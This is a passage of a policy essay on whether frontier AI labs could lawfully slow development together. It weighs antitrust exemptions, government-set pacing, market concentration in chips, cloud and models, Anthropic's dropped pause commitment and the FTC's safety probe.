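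Customers pay for the delay. Say they buy 50 million units of AI work a month from the three labs at $20 a unit, and the new models would have lowered the price to $12. If they keep buying the same amount, the pact costs them an extra $8 on each of the 300 million units they buy over six months, or $2.4 billion. The labs also postpone spending $3 billion on training. They could benefit financially from the pact even if all their executives cared only about safety.

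A fourth lab that was six months behind and had not joined the agreement would catch up during the pause and could undercut the others, which would help customers. But it would also reach the frontier without having promised anything, so the three labs would want it to join or would end the pause. Amodei has said that Anthropic would prefer to limit only the very best models and leave companies that are catching up alone. This answers part of the "moat-digging" charge, since the fourth lab would gain ground. But it would face the limit as soon as it drew level, so it could never pass the leaders, and newcomers usually win customers by passing them.

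Foreign labs would benefit in the same way. If Chinese open-weight models are about four months behind, as Doctorow says, and their developers kept up their pace during a six-month pause, they would catch up after four months and finish two months ahead. They might not keep up that pace, because they could run short of chips or depend on copying American advances. Amodei wants export controls on chips for this reason, and he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, though a six-month pause could erase it.

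### Can a lab slow down alone?

The companies' best argument is that none of them can slow down alone. If only one of the three labs waits, the other two still release their models in July. The cautious lab loses customers to them, and the world gets almost no extra time. This is a collective action problem, in which all the companies might prefer to slow down but each is worse off if it goes first.

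CA23 (2026), who criticizes Anthropic in the LessWrong essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can control and then plans to use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic could stop for only a few weeks before a rival passed it. OpenAI's partial pause after the Hugging Face break-in shows that a lab can stop briefly on its own after a serious accident, but not that it could do so for half a year. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

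Dave Karpf, a political scientist who studies the technology industry, accepts that competition can make AI more dangerous but doesn't trust the companies to fix the problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. In a shorter piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

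Embedding evaluators in every lab creates another difficulty, because the monitoring that a safety pact needs would also help hold a cartel together. Cartels often collapse because members cheat secretly, and evaluators would make cheating much easier to detect. It would help if the evaluators reported to a public agency rather than to the other labs.

In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argues that pacing would be strategically useful to frontier labs even if their desire for it is sincere, because it would give them time to reduce the "overhangs" that advancing models create. The term usually refers to abilities a technology already has but people haven't yet put to use. In the example, the three labs could spend the six months turning old models into better products, without worrying that a rival was about to make those models obsolete.

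Stoller's principles give strong reasons to oppose the exemption, though this is an inference from his argument rather than a report of his view. The largest companies would jointly decide how fast their own market moved and would present this as a technical necessity. But his industry-by-industry approach does little about the dangers that worry Amodei, which can appear during training, before a bank or hospital regulator has anything to regulate.

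### Safety talks without an exemption

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) make the antimonopoly case most bluntly in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, where they call the request for an exemption a ruse. They still accept safety talks, but want to structure them as a temporary arrangement until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

The law already allows some talks of this kind. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that labs can do more safety work together than the debate over a waiver suggests, through existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The experts consulted by the Chamber mention two of these routes. Labs could set common standards through an independent standards body, or they could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which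 officials state whether they currently intend to challenge it.

Applied to the three labs, the law probably works out roughly as follows:

| What the labs might do | Would they need an exemption? |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about a security flaw or a model's dangerous behavior | Usually not, if they avoid prices and release plans |
| Adopt a common safety test through a standards body | Usually not, unless they use the test to shut out rivals |
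| Each decide separately to delay training until a model passes its own tests | No, because they have made no agreement |
| Jointly ask Congress to order a delay | No, because the law protects joint lobbying |
| Agree with each other to delay training for six months | Probably |

Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted the antitrust agencies to issue guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not name the experts or say how many there were, so their answers are a poor guide to opinion among antitrust lawyers. One expert noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a business review letter would suit the problem well but lacked confidence in today's agencies.

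Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, is more worried that the mere risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from joint testing and information sharing, even when the benefits are clear. In Lawfare he suggests that Congress could create a safe harbor, a defined set of activities that companies can undertake without fear of prosecution, or copy the exemption it made in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. The cyber-threat exemption would be a useful model for the first row of the table but not the last, because it doesn't let companies exchange information about "future competitive planning", and a schedule for training new models looks a lot like that.

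### Letting the government set the pace

A law that ordered every frontier lab to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement. Some antitrust experts and safety advocates agree. One of the Chamber's experts rejected an antitrust exemption and called for regulation before AI systems are released, arguing that major developers had shown they would not protect the public without it. The employees who signed the July petition also addressed it to Washington, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to agree to an international halt.

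Amodei has moved in this direction. In September, his second step was for companies to coordinate, with government support where the law required it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) describes the same step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He now proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and include some form of pacing. He wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, which is a considerable change from Anthropic's October draft bill, which would have overridden much state law. He also does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

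Zvi Mowshowitz supports the federal floor and continued liability but has little faith in Anthropic's example. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company encourages others to race by racing itself. He thinks liability is vital but can't ensure safety alone, because the companies' incentives differ from the public's.

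Government control of the pace of AI development carries the same risk of political abuse as government reviews of new models. A waiver would not remove this risk, since officials who can grant one can also threaten to withdraw it. A statute with published limits, which a lab could challenge in court, would leave officials less discretion than a waiver or a private understanding with the White House.

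## Would more competition make AI safer?

Amodei argues for a joint slowdown because he sees competition between labs as a danger, while Stoller and his allies think there is too little of it. Both could be right, because competition is weak in some parts of the AI industry and fierce in others.

### Chips and cloud computing

Narechania and Sitaraman divide AI into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models, and the applications people use. They found heavy concentration in chips and cloud computing. Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for AI graphics chips in 2023. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures those chips, and only Samsung makes anything similar. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the smallest chips, which cost up to $200 million each. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, through which other companies rent the chips.

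Nvidia has more serious challengers now. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that Google entered the chip market with its own processors, called TPUs. In February 2026 Meta reportedly agreed to rent TPUs for billions of dollars, and it signed a deal worth over $100 billion with Nvidia's rival AMD, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. But Nvidia had just reported an annual profit of $120 billion, more than 25 times its profit three years earlier. The TPU deal also made Meta dependent on Google, one of its main rivals in AI, so more competition in chips could strengthen Google elsewhere.

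Suppliers are also buying stakes in their customers. The same week, OpenAI raised $110 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Goldstein and Salib reply that investors like these don't control the labs outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI fight as often as they cooperate. That is true, but a lab that gets its computing power and money from the same few companies is in a poor position to bargain with them.

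### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Narechania has argued that the market for AI models is a natural monopoly because training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost keeps falling as a firm gains customers. Those customers also supply data that improves the model and attracts more customers.

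Antitrust suits take years and deal with one company's conduct at a time, so Narechania and Sitaraman want rules that apply in advance. The government could bar a cloud company from owning models that compete with its customers' models, or require it to serve every lab on equal terms. The government could also require AI products to work with each other, so that customers can switch easily.

Goldstein and Salib think training costs are too small to keep rivals out. They give rough figures of $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it and over $10 billion in revenue. One firm would spend $6 billion to serve everyone, while two firms that each trained a model and split the customers would spend $7 billion in total. On these figures AI still fits the textbook definition of a natural monopoly, but the second firm adds only $1 billion in costs, and each firm could make a $1.5 billion profit.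 Actual profits would be lower, because rivals cut prices and labs spend heavily on research. Frontier labs were still losing money when Goldstein and Salib wrote.

Goldstein and Salib's argument about imitation is better. They expect followers to keep matching the leaders about six months later, and they cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a $100 million model for $50 million in eight months or $12.5 million in two years. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a better model, after a training run that cost just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it.

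Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data will protect the leaders, because labs now improve models largely by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. Prices have fallen, as they would in a competitive market. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) for o3 in 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. Goldstein and Salib would leave the market alone for now, because the hope of temporary market power encourages companies to invent things.

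Goldstein is a research affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, and Salib advises it on law and policy. Readers who suspect safety advocates of protecting the labs might therefore distrust the essay. But the Center led the November statement against Anthropic, and anyone can check the prices and training costs.

The essay's narrow scope matters more, because Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips, cloud computing and phones, where most of the evidence of concentration lies. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models can solve the problem, because developers of these models still need chips and cloud services from the same few suppliers. A few companies can therefore have power over everyone who builds or uses AI models, even when many good models are available.

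### Google's models and Google's reach

Competitors' models have outranked Google's, although Stoller thought in January 2026 that Google's data and distribution made it nearly untouchable. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index of AI models in late October, when only selected users had access to it. But Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon, the model Google released in November, third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

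User numbers are a better test of distribution. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), up from just over 800 million for ChatGPT the previous October. Monthly counts make Gemini's audience look larger by comparison, since they include people who open the app only once in a month. Both user counts grew by roughly half in a year, but Gemini's should have grown much faster if distribution decided which chatbot people use.

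However, the app's figures don't cover everyone who uses Gemini through other products. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, describes a report from the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, about AI agents that shop, book and send messages for people. Colville lists 29 Google products around Gemini, including Android, Chrome, Gmail and Maps, compared with 18 around Microsoft's Copilot. Agents need access to products like these to do their work, so Google's reach could matter more for agents than it has for chatbots.

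The deal to put Gemini inside Siri is also ambiguous. *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech’s Antitrust Catch-22* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) compares it to the search agreement that a judge found anticompetitive, under which iPhone users were free to switch search engines but almost never did. But *Apple-Google AI Deal Brings Competition Policy Questions Into Sharper Focus* (Kshirsagar, 2026) notes that Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for Gemini, whereas Google paid Apple under the search agreement. A company that pays to be the default may be buying protection from competition, but Apple seems to have been buying a model it couldn't build well enough itself. The deal still gives Google a place on hundreds of millions of phones.

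### How competition could help

Competition limits what any one company can do with its power. Colville fears that whoever controls people's AI agents could choose what those people buy and which news they see, or cut off access to services for political ends. People with several agents to choose from could switch to another one.

Governments benefit from having alternatives too. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Amodei refused to lift restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and a senior Pentagon official accused him of wanting to "personally control the US Military". The charge would have been more serious if Anthropic had been the only supplier, but the Pentagon also reached an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI to use its model in classified systems. The drawback is that a customer who dislikes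 one lab's ethical limits can look for one with fewer.

Being able to switch companies protects customers best from harms they notice, such as high prices or misuse of their data. It does less to protect people who aren't customers. Suppose a lab could spend $50 million on tests that would lower the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, and the accident would cost outsiders $10 billion. The tests would save outsiders $100 million on average, twice what they cost. But the lab's customers would get little of that benefit and might prefer a cheaper rival that skipped the tests. Adding more labs would not correct this, though making labs pay for the damage they cause would help.

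Regulators might also face weaker lobbies if no company were very large, because smaller companies have less money to spend and their interests often conflict. But lobbying on AI grew while competition between labs was intense. Transformer reports that, according to the campaign group Public Citizen, 26% of all federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, up 168% since 2022. Rivals can still agree that they want weak rules, so breaking up large companies wouldn't necessarily divide their lobby.

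### How competition could hurt

Racing between labs works against these benefits. A lab with a six-month lead can spend several months testing a model and still release it first, but a lab with a one-week lead can't. The labs cite this collective action problem as their reason for wanting to slow down together.

More labs also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each lab had a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one accident would be about 6% with three labs and 18% with ten. These invented figures assume that no lab cuts corners. But an accident at a dominant company could be worse because so many people would depend on it. Narechania and Sitaraman similarly warn that the failure of a single supplier could damage critical infrastructure.

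If rivals can cheaply match a leading model in six months, they may also match its ability to break into computers. Anthropic could limit access to its Mythos model because few others had anything like it. The faster its rivals catch up, the less time such a restriction gives everyone else to fix their software.

### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic provided some of the clearest evidence of race dynamics in February 2026, when it rewrote its responsible scaling policy, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The new policy drops Anthropic's promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic says it will still keep to the original terms if it has a substantial lead, so its caution depends on how close its rivals are.

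Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped its promise would lead to legislation or an international treaty, but neither had come. If Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, Kaplan said, "I don't think we'd have any real credibility" to talk about risks. Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies, was that the old commitments created pressure to understate a model's capabilities in internal assessments and did little for safety. A monopolist would face that pressure too, because pausing would cost it money.

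Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, accepted that Anthropic wouldn't make the world much safer by withholding a model if others were releasing equally dangerous ones. But Hashim objected to the company's claim that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, when "will not" would be more accurate. Anthropic had given up the principle that a company shouldn't build what it can't confidently make safe, and Hashim hoped this would at least strengthen the case for binding rules.

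Anthropic's explanation is self-serving but plausible. The company was competing with OpenAI for customers and investors, and it might have lost both during a long pause. Yet it defied the Pentagon in the same week, at considerable commercial risk, so competition doesn't force a lab to abandon every principle that could hurt its business.

Some ways of increasing competition would intensify the race among AI labs less than others. If regulators made Google offer rival assistants on Android, people would have more choice, and nobody would have to build another frontier lab. Easier access to customers might still make a leading model more valuable and so intensify the race a little. Public money for a new frontier lab would intensify it more directly.

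### What antitrust can reach

Antitrust law can deal with several of the harms that worry Stoller, but only if the facts fit:

| Harm | Can antitrust law reach it? |
|---|---|
| Rivals agree to set prices through the same AI system | Yes, if someone can prove the agreement |
| A dominant company shuts rival assistants out of phones or browsers | Yes, but the case may take years |
| A cloud company cuts off a lab that competes with it | Sometimes, though courts rarely make a company deal with its rivals |
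| A dominant company buys a struggling lab | Often, if the government challenges the purchase |
| A small company releases a dangerous model | No, unless it has also broken a competition rule |

The Google search case shows that antitrust law can reach AI but works slowly. The Justice Department sued in 2020, and the fight over remedies eventually extended to Google's AI business. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, notes that it also extended to a product that didn't exist when the case began.

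Merger law may soon matter more. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that an AI crash like those that hit the railroads could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The government could try to block such purchases, but a failing lab might then close.

A small company with a dangerous model may have no monopoly power and no agreements with other companies. Breaking up Google would not stop it, and cheaper training makes it easier for such companies to exist. A rule against releasing certain models without testing would cover them, but critics accuse the big labs of wanting such rules. In this case, a safety law that exempts companies with low revenue could leave out the one that most needs regulating.

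### Smith's objection to the antimonopoly movement

The economics writer Noah Smith spent years supporting tougher antitrust enforcement. In Noahpinion's *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*, he argues that antimonopoly "should be a tool, not an obsession". His main target is Barry Lynn, the founder of the Open Markets Institute, who blames monopoly for almost every social ill. Smith also criticizes Stoller for attacking supporters of *Abundance*, a book by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, as servants of oligarchy when they might have been allies.

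Smith complains that the movement often targets low-profit industries, such as grocery stores and airlines. The Biden administration blocked JetBlue's purchase of Spirit Airlines. Spirit later went out of business, and 17,000 people lost their jobs. The same could happen to an AI lab in a market crash. Smith adds that economists still disagree about whether markups, the gap between companies' prices and costs, have risen much across the economy.

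In Smith's view, a company that isn't making profits isn't controlling its market. This suggests that Nvidia has market power and that the frontier labs that were losing money do not. The rule is too strict in general, because a company can accept losses for years in the hope of dominating a market later, and Google can pay for Gemini out of its profits from search. But it is a good reason not to assume that a famous AI company must be a monopoly.

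Smith does not defend the labs, and says AI has made him more worried about corporate power. Stoller is also less single-minded than Lynn appears in Smith's account, since he approaches AI industry by industry and includes fraud and other ordinary crimes. The objection still applies if Stoller treats the danger of a model itself as a distraction from who owns it.

### Where the two camps meet

Some people worry about extreme risks from AI because they worry about concentrated power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an essay by an Oxford economist, examines an unlikely but catastrophic outcome of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs as well as people at a wide range of mental tasks. In this scenario, governments under pressure from foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies use that advantage to buy up other industries,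 then become so closely tied to the security state that they can punish whole countries by cutting off their AI. Carvalho calls competition policy a "critical tool" for preventing this.

A safety advocate and an antimonopolist could both accept much of this argument. But Carvalho notes that this mechanism depends on how easily rivals can catch up, so it is less likely if Goldstein and Salib are right about imitation. Carvalho also describes dangers that do not depend on concentration, which competition between AI companies would not prevent. Elites might stop supporting schools and democratic institutions once they no longer needed other people's labor, and workers might stop learning skills that machines had mastered.

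Stoller has also moved a little closer to safety advocates. Belshaw (2026), in *Big Tech & AI*, quotes at length from Stoller's BIG essay "AI is an elite crime spree", where Stoller argues that officials already fail to enforce the law against powerful companies. As an example, he cites Attorney General Todd Blanche's announcement that the Justice Department leans strongly against suing AI companies. Stoller says he would not oppose new rules or agencies, but he finds such proposals "besides the point" because the same reluctance would weaken any new law. He is more open to regulation here than his earlier comparison of AI to the wheel suggested. He also identifies a real weakness in safety laws, though better enforcement of old laws wouldn't necessarily stop a lab from training a model it can't control.

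The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) soon offered a partial test of his argument by investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, as Walker (2026) reported on September 30 in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later it sent requests of more than 50 pages each, demanding documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Curi's source said the agency also planned to make top AI executives testify. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

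The inquiry concerns consumer protection, not antitrust. Federal law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not a company has a monopoly, so the FTC could act against any lab that misled customers about its safeguards or carelessly caused them serious harm they couldn't reasonably avoid. That makes consumer protection law better suited than antitrust to some safety problems, and using it fits Stoller's preference for existing laws.

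However, the investigation began only after the incidents and has not yet led to enforcement. Consumer protection law is also poorly suited to addressing harm to people who never bought the product. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since nobody can accuse a lab of breaking a safety pledge it has already dropped.
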